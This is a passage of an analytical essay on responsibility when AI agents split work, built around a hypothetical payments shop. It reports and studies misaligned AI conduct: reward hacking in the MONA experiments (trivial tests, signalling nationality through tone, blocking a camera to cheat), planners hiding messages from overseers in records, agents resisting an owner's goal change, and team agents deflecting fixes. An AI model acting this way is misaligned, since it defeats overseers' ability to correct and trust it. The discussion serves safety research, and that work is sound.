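Managers can also delegate the review. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes a system that removes old feature flags, which are switches for turning parts of a program on or off. AI agents help make each change, and a separate automated reviewer checks it before it goes to the team that owns the code. Uber has removed more than 16,000 flags this way. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed over 1,300 hours, but the work was spread over many teams,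 each deciding only about code it already knew.

Sumner's AI reviewers also applied a standard that a person had chosen, that the new code should behave like the old. An AI reviewer takes on the integrator's role when it has to choose the standard itself, such as by deciding that catching more fraud is worth slower accounts. The head engineer can keep that decision by writing down the priority beforehand, or by asking to see every change that makes one part of the program worse to improve another.

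Some companies intend to delegate more than this. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption, and Bodkin and colleagues quote his view that Anthropic is moving from the third to the fourth. At the third stage, people already step in only for exceptions. At the fourth, Claude would start most of the agents itself, and people would "steer by intent", saying what they wanted while Claude chose most of the jobs, including which ones to put off.

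Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to test whether people still understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. As a group, those people would need to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly, though no one person would have to know everything. If they failed, development that depended on that piece would stop until they fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully when they know an audit is possible, since an earlier experiment found that people who felt accountable for their decisions relied less blindly on automation.

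Nobody has yet shown that such audits work at an AI company, and stopping development would be expensive. But the shop could try the idea with little effort. In August, before anyone orders job 140, an auditor could ask the head engineer why refunds wait sixty seconds. If the engineer didn't know, the shop wouldn't change the refund code until somebody had asked the banks.

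## Who is responsible when many narrow components contribute

Suppose nobody does that audit. The worker on job 140 removes the sixty-second wait, refunds start to fail, and a customer waiting for $300 wants to know who is responsible. The worker in September followed the order and passed the tests, and the worker in January got refunds working. Neither the head engineer, who ordered faster refunds, nor whoever built the test system knew about the bank's rule.

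The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson preferred to ask what each person did and whether they could have done otherwise.

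In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. Its software had faults, its engineers had left out safety locks that earlier models had, and its operators had learned to ignore frequent error messages. Nissenbaum also pointed out that programs consist of modules, often written by different people, so a failure can involve many parts as well as many people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains that blame requires both causing a harm and being at fault. The cause is hard to find when many people contribute, and the habit of treating bugs as inevitable makes it hard to see any fault.

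### Cause, blame and the duty to watch

The customer could be asking who caused the failure, who deserves blame for it, or who had a duty to monitor the whole program, and the answers can differ.

A simple test counts something as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. By this test, the missing note, the deleted wait, the order for faster refunds and the incomplete tests were all causes. But if the worker on job 140 had refused, the shop could have given the job to another copy of the same model, which might have deleted the wait too. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) calls this the excuse from alternative cause. If it excuses one worker, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is left to hold responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no replacement available, the failure would not have happened without it.

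Blame also depends on what people knew and what choices they had. The head engineer could not have guessed this bank's rule. But Thompson argues that managers can be at fault for a particular mistake they didn't foresee if they should have expected mistakes of that kind. Anyone who orders 200 jobs from workers who never meet should expect the reasons for some earlier decisions to get lost.

Today's AI systems probably can't deserve blame, and a worker whose episode has ended can't answer questions or do better next time. Any blame would have to fall on the people who ordered the work, built the model or designed the tests.

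Even after everyone has accepted their share of the blame, the shares may seem far too small for the harm. Thompson proposes appointing people to monitor how an organization is arranged and change it when necessary. If they neglect this duty, they can be blamed for the next disaster, even if many people contribute to it. These overseers must be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because much inside knowledge comes from friendships with colleagues. Giving each file an owner doesn't create such an overseer, since the date formats clashed between files.

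### Three sound checkers and an inconsistent decision

One way to share the duty is to let several checkers vote. Suppose three AI checkers decide whether the shop can release a new fraud check, which requires that both its data and its model are fit for use:

| | Are the data fit? | Is the model fit? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Checker 3 | No | Yes | No |
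| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each checker's own answers are consistent. Most of the checkers accept the data and most accept the model, but most reject a release that requires only acceptable data and an acceptable model.

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of votes, treat all voters alike, decide every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always produce complete and consistent answers. Any rule the shop chooses must therefore give up at least one of these conditions. The shop could let the votes on data and model settle the release, which overrules two of the three checkers. It could count only the votes on the release, but then the group has no consistent reasons for its decision. Or it could give one checker the final say.

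The choice affects how many mistakes the shop makes. Suppose each checker judges the data and the model separately, and each judgment has an independent 80 percent chance of being right. If both are fit, voting on them separately leads to a release 80 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent when the checkers vote only on the release. If the data are fit but the model isn't, separate votes lead to a mistaken release 9 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent. The checkers' votes don't settle whether the extra good releases are worth the extra bad ones, so somebody has to decide that.

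### Can a group be responsible when no member is?

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) defines the problem as a case in which a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. It also separates several meanings of responsibility, including blame, liability and an obligation to make something happen. The distinction helps the customer, because the shop can owe the $300 whether or not anyone deserves blame.

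Philosophers disagree about how often nobody is responsible. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) discusses a committee with three requirements instead of two. In the shop, the third might be that the tests are adequate. If each checker rejects a different requirement, every requirement still passes by two votes to one, and the shop releases a system that all three checkers would have stopped. Pettit argues that in such a case no member is responsible for the decision.

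Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, disagree. They hold people responsible for an outcome if they can act on their own judgment, contributed to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Each committee member could have voted no on every requirement, even those that seemed satisfied. Braham and van Hees think such strategic voting is reasonable, so they see no gap in responsibility (a "responsibility void") here.

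Their reply works less well for AI checkers, because the shop wants honest answers and would probably train the checkers not to misreport the data, even to stop a release. It would be better to let each checker object to the release directly.

Braham and van Hees accept that voids can arise elsewhere. If two friends forget to agree on whether to meet at the station or at a café, and they choose different places, neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had a choice that made meeting more likely. The workers who stored dates were in the same position if they couldn't communicate. There were three formats and no worker knew which the others would choose, so any format a worker picked had a 1 in 9 chance of matching both of the others.

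Duijf and Van De Putte find a similar pattern in voting. If voters can answer strategically, voids can't occur under rules where a yes to a given question always pushes the decision in the same direction, as in the checkers' vote. They can occur when answers have to match. In one example, experts approve a farm policy only if it treats farmers fairly and either produces extra food that people need or produces none when none is needed. If all the experts say it would produce extra food that nobody needs, they reject it. No expert has a clearly better way to prevent the rejection, because changing an answer about production or need could help or hurt, depending on how the others vote. Coherence often depends on matching, so voids may be more common in integration than in ordinary approval votes.

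Braham and van Hees also prove that no procedure with at least three possible outcomes can guarantee both that someone is always responsible and that everyone responsible is responsible for the same things, unless one person can force any outcome. They would rather let people be responsible for different things than have nobody responsible. In the shop, one worker can be responsible for refunds and another for the accounts, as long as somebody is also responsible for how the two fit together.

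### Suppliers and the law

The shop's components may also come from different companies. One company might train a language model, another might turn it into a fraud-checking service, and the shop might connect that service to its payments. In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called this an algorithmic supply chain. They also described an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can't see who supplies its suppliers or uses what it sells. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites them for the point that responsibility for complex, modular AI falls on many actors.

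*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why risks can be missed when a system has several suppliers. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential or may not realize it has created one, and some risks appear only when different companies' technologies interact. The paper recommends dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

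The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts most of the duties for a high-risk AI system on its provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. The provider must have written agreements with its component suppliers that specify the information and technical access it needs, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. Companies that make general-purpose models must give documentation to those that build on them. The provider must also monitor the system after release, including its interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which is close to a duty to monitor the combined system.

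An integrator can become a provider without building a model. Under the Act, judging whether people are creditworthy is a high-risk use, but detecting financial fraud is not. If the shop began using its fraud check to decide which customers could pay in installments, it would take on a provider's duties.

These duties don't cover ordinary refund software. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

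A separate EU directive on product liability covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. When several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, without first working out each company's share. The directive covers harm such as injury, property damage and data loss, so it wouldn't help with a late refund.

### What AI agents do when the whole is nobody's job

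Responsibility can also get lost among copies of a single model. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that teams of AI agents were better than single agents at achieving business goals but less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why and tested remedies.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445.

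The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the program among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. They tested five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

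In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles that were popular but not misinformation, and again couldn't fully achieve both goals. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another.

Records of the sepsis runs suggest why the teams did worse. Their agents less often ran the whole program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some said that another agent should do it, and others argued that it didn't need fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. The researchers didn't randomly assign these behaviors, so the adjustment doesn't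 prove that the behaviors caused the gap. In the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16 percent of the gap.

The table shows how much each arrangement improved the safety score over the ordinary team, averaged over the five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
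| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

One of the eight coders acted as the safety lead, with instructions to make the whole system safe and permission to change any file. Before dividing the work, the project manager wrote a document setting out safety requirements for the whole system. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, though in the news task it closed only about two-thirds of the average gap.

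Several more obvious remedies didn't reliably work, including having agents review one another's code, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for it. Requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager wasn't enough either.

These results cover only Claude models. "Safer" here also means more expensive, since catching more sepsis cases requires treating more patients. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard. They note that the coders were partly just following instructions, and that agents that freely went beyond their assignments could be dangerous in other ways.

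### Does a safety lead restore responsibility or only attention?

In the sepsis task, much of the benefit of having a lead seems to have come from more testing and fixing of the whole program. This takes authority as well as attention, because a coder who notices a fault in someone else's file may not have permission to change it. The lead was responsible for watching the whole program and had the authority to fix it.

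But the lead had nobody to answer to. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as an obligation to explain oneself to others who can question, judge and perhaps penalize the person explaining. An AI safety lead could explain why its program missed a patient, but a penalty would mean little to an agent that stops when the job ends. The people who appointed it would still have to answer for its instructions, its powers and the decision to rely on it.

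Naming a person instead can go wrong if that person lacks the means to do the job. An article on AIhub describes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A head engineer who has to approve 200 jobs an hour would be in that position. To have real responsibility, the engineer would need time to examine the whole program and the power to stop a release.

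### Do separate components make fault easier to trace?

Splitting the work can also help people find out what went wrong. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes reviewability, a proposal by Cobbe and colleagues that organizations keep suitable records throughout the process, from choosing the problem to using the result, so that others can examine their decisions. Separate jobs are natural places to keep these records, since each has an order, a worker and a result.

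Suppose the shop saves a copy of its program after each of its 200 jobs. When refunds fail, an engineer can test the copy from halfway through the year, then keep halving the range that contains the first failure. About eight tests will find the job that broke refunds, because eight halvings can narrow 256 possibilities to one. If one large neural network did all the work internally, the engineer would have no comparable list of changes to search.

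This is an advantage over an opaque system, but not necessarily over a lasting agent, which can also keep a log and save its work. Srinivasan and colleagues examined the records of single agents as well as teams. The teams' records also showed which agent noticed a problem and which agent it expected to fix it. But when components come from different companies, an investigator may be unable to get all the records.

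The search also needs a test that reproduces the failure, which the shop didn't have. Even with one, the search would lead to job 140, whose worker followed the order, and the engineer would still have to go back to job 12 to find the missing note. The records of the three date jobs would be even less help in assigning blame. They could show that someone had failed in a duty only if the shop had already assigned someone to check that the formats matched.

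## Whether an AI integrator must be an open-ended agent

If the shop's head engineer has too little time to check that everything fits together, the shop could give the job to an AI system. Richard Ngo and Nate Soares expect any system good enough at this job to be much like an open-ended agent. Such an agent has broad knowledge, a long memory, the authority to assign work, and a lasting goal that it defends. A system can have some of these properties without the rest. For example, a log has only a long memory, and a taxi company's dispatch program assigns work all day with very little knowledge.

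### What the payments program needs

The shop's integrator needs broad knowledge to realize that the accounts can wait and that the date 03/04 is ambiguous. But a large language model has this knowledge in every session, however short.

The integrator also needs a long memory, because the reason for the sixty-second wait still mattered eight months later. That memory can consist of records that other people can read.

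The integrator needs authority to settle the dispute over memory on the server, but the shop can limit that authority. It might let the integrator order jobs of up to $50 and reject finished work, but not change its own budget or instructions.

Whether the integrator needs a goal is a harder question. Selling in euros takes months to set up, so something has to keep the project going, though a line in a file might be enough. The worker on the fraud check would get more memory by persuading the integrator to change its priorities, and some customers would like refunds they aren't owed. The integrator has to defend its goal against both, but not against the shop's owner. Resisting the owner would not have prevented any of the shop's failures.

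Soares could reply that developers may be unable to train one kind of firmness without the other. Whether he is right depends on how developers train the system.

### Three designs in between

One design splits the overseer's work into weekly jobs. Each Monday, a planner starts afresh from the records and the owner's goals. It can make any tradeoff if the records describe both sides, such as putting off the euro accounts until the shared currency converter is ready, but it misses tradeoffs that depend on something nobody wrote down.

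An integrator that restarts with each plan may also fail to follow through on long projects. Suppose a redesign of the refund code needs eight weekly plans, and each planner after the first has a 10 percent chance of deciding that something else matters more. The redesign then has only a 48 percent chance of lasting through all seven restarts (0.9^7). If the records explain the redesign and planners need a new reason to drop it, each planner's chance of dropping it might fall to 1 percent, which would raise the redesign's chance of lasting to 93 percent. People could read and change the rule that keeps projects going, but the rule would also protect bad projects.

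A fixed coordinating program, like the timer and the rule about memory, makes only the tradeoffs somebody foresaw. It can stop any job that exceeds its budget, but it would never detect the clashing date formats or cancel a job that had become pointless.

A lasting agent whose goal other people may change can make the widest range of tradeoffs, and it can act on a suspicion it never wrote down. However, it may resist a change of goal or fail to prepare for one. Suppose a shop's agent has the goal of reducing fraud, and the owner may decide in July to put fast payments first. An agent that cares only about fraud has a reason to prevent that. Developers could try to make it indifferent to the change, but then it would have no reason to prepare for the change either. In May it might accept a $2,000 discount for signing a long contract with a thorough but slow fraud-checking company, although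 canceling in July would cost $10,000. If there is a 50% chance that the owner changes the goal, the shop loses $3,000 on average by signing. The owner would have to tell the agent to keep the option of switching open.

### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

Restarting the planner every week doesn't guarantee that it will optimize only for that week's results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, revealed if a program with enough ability and practice would learn that behavior, and pursued if the program actually does it.

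Suppose the planner can spend an hour this week to save three hours next week. There is an incentive to do this, because the shop would gain two hours. But if developers score each week separately and train the planner only on that week's score, the hour counts only as a loss, so the incentive stays hidden.

Selection over longer periods can still favor a planner that invests for later weeks. Suppose the developers run 20 versions of the planner for a year and keep the one with the best annual result. A version that makes the investment every week spends 52 hours and saves 153, since the last investment saves time only after the year ends. The developers will favor this version even though investing never improved the score for the same week. The habit is useful here, but they could just as easily end up favoring a planner that wrote misleading records to get a bigger budget the following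 week.

Good behavior is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden from a program, because the program may not have found a way to exploit it yet. The paper therefore uses "unit tests", worlds so simple that a program would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

### Judging each step before the results are in

Scoring each week separately also seems to remove the long view that an integrator needs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to supply it from outside. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximize

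r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for its current step and the other terms are later rewards. Under MONA, it maximizes only

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's judgment of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer must make that judgment without seeing the results.

The overseer's approval works like the penalty on the robot's left door, which let the robot take account of the rest of the trip without planning it. The difference from ordinary training matters when the robot can game its score. If it could disable the step counter somewhere beyond the left door, ordinary training would teach it to prefer that door, whereas under MONA it would do so only if the overseer saw a good reason to go there.

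Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score in an unwanted way through steps that work only together.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution. The researchers scored the solution on the model's own tests. They also rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any code could pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It scored well, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the programs were better.

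In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but signaled nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was changed from a Welsh teacher to an English one. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without access to the nationality.

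The shop's weekly planner would be in a similar position, since each planner writes records for the next. If developers trained it on results over many weeks, it could learn to pass messages to later planners that the head engineer would read as ordinary notes.

The last environment was a small grid in which a program had to push one block into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. The program could cheat by blocking the camera's view and pushing in two blocks. Each block added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so cheating raised the score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. A program that looked only one step ahead, guided by an overseer's approval, did the job without cheating, while programs with longer horizons cheated. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's judgments, the program needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job at all.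 Even with large errors, some horizons produced good work without cheating.

A program trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize. AlphaGo once made a move that top Go players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still catch.

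It also leaves some problems unsolved. A program can still cheat in a single step, for example by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It may also have picked up a goal elsewhere in its training. The approval also has to be independent of results. When the researchers instead based it on how a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the hidden signals about nationality came back.

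Under MONA, the shop would score each weekly plan by how promising it looked to the head engineer. This could let the planner account for the long term without training it to pursue outcomes next year. But the engineer would have to recognize a good plan, and the shop wanted an AI integrator partly because the engineer had no time to keep track of everything. The language models in these experiments also took only two steps per episode, whereas the shop's integrator would have to integrate other people's work for a year.

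### Which habits varied training spreads

An integrator handles many kinds of work, so developers would probably train it on many kinds, which may affect the goals it develops. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

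Suppose developers can do only 1,000 practice runs, split evenly among the kinds of task they use. A habit that helps only with refunds can grow stronger in 500 runs if there are two kinds of task, but in only ten if there are 100. A habit that helps with every task, such as working out what the grader rewards, can grow stronger in all 1,000 runs either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at first.

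*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulated system that a trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. Suppose 20 percent of a planner's draft plans include a request to keep the planner running longer. The grader ignores these requests, but the drafts that include them happen to be more careful and score 0.8 on average, while the rest score 0.6. If each training round multiplies every kind of draft in proportion to its score, the share with the request rises to 25 percent after one round and about 82 percent after ten. If no draft had included the request, the share would have stayed at zero.

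A determination to protect their projects could spread among planners in this way if it went along with good planning. That would support Soares, but so far it is only a possibility. The evidence on reward-seeking is also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run sided more with their grader against users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

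Seeking reward is also different from having a lasting goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, so a planner with week-long episodes would care little about next month. But the essay argues that several related motivations are about as plausible. For example, a planner that wanted its developers to keep using it would care a lot about next month.

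### An AI chief executive

Anthropic tested something close to the shop's problem by having a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, Anthropic gave Claudius tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window. Claudius lost money, partly by giving employees discounts whenever they asked.

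In the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, although each gave up the full price of an item. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite Cash.

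Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts. An employee also persuaded Claudius to announce that someone else had been elected chief executive, and people had to step in.

Other changes helped more. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic compares these procedures to institutional memory. A separate agent for custom clothing also did well, probably because its job was clearly distinct from selling snacks. This is some evidence that fixed rules and clear boundaries can do part of an integrator's work better than a weak integrator can. The models are now more than a year old, though, and employees were deliberately trying to trick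 them.

The agents abandoned their goals too easily. A better chief executive would have had to defend the shop's interests against customers, while still stepping down when Anthropic asked.

### Research and office work

Open-ended research requires similar judgment, because somebody has to divide time among competing ideas and decide when to abandon one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

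The agents did all the engineering, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas on small datasets and gave them up within ten hours. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit the agents had been told to follow.

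Working on one project for six days didn't give these agents good judgment about the whole. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper found many of the faults that human experts later found. The long-running agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. A fresh planner might have been more willing to start again, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test one. They also can't tell whether the reviewer had good judgment or would have rejected even a good paper, because both papers were bad.

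The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. A larger and more recent test, *Into the Unknown* (2026), takes the research direction from the original paper's author, so the agent doesn't have to choose one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that none of 135 submissions from nine agents passed all three stages of its grading, and only 21 passed the first, on research integrity. Choosing the direction is therefore not the only difficulty.

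The research group Epoch AI tested models on ordinary office tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

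These tests all measure competence, not whether an agent has a persistent goal. An agent can pursue a goal persistently and still fail to run a shop, and a planner could integrate work very well without having any goals beyond the end of the week. The results show that today's models are weak integrators, but not whether a strong one would have persistent goals.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

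Integration doesn't seem to require a system that defends its goal against its owner. The evidence favors Drexler on this point, because records, limited authority and outside approval can each replace part of a lasting agent. It is much less clear that this combination would perform as well. The critics' best evidence is that MONA reduces performance, most of all when the integrator understands something that its overseer doesn't.

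Researchers could test this by running the same long project, such as a simulated year of the payments program, under two integrators with the same model, workers and tools. One would last the whole project, keeping its own history and summarizing it as it chose. The other would restart each week with only the owner's goals and records that people can read.

The restarted planner and the lasting integrator should get the same total compute, including what the planner uses to read the records. If the records take 100,000 tokens to read, reading them every week for a year takes 5.2 million tokens, and the lasting integrator should be free to use that many for thinking.

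The researchers would plant three difficulties: a bank with an unusual rule in January, two jobs competing for memory in March, and a customer statement in December that needs matching dates. In July the owner would change the main goal, at a point when the integrator could delay or undermine the change. The researchers would score the finished program and the integrator's response to the new goal separately.

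Drexler would expect the two programs to be about equally good. Ngo would expect the restarted integrator to fall behind, especially in versions of the project where the jobs affect one another more. Soares would expect whichever integrator was better at overcoming the planted difficulties to also be more likely to resist the new goal. If the restarted integrator did well but also resisted, its records might be carrying the old goal from week to week, in which case the short episodes would have provided little protection.

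If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the researchers would need about 63 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. If each run cost $1,339, as Cursor's cheapest SQLite project did, the 126 runs would cost about $169,000, roughly what Sumner spent rewriting Bun. A simulated year could well cost more. A capable model might also realize that the shop was simulated and accept the new goal for that reason, so the researchers would learn more from an integrator that resisted than from one that didn't.
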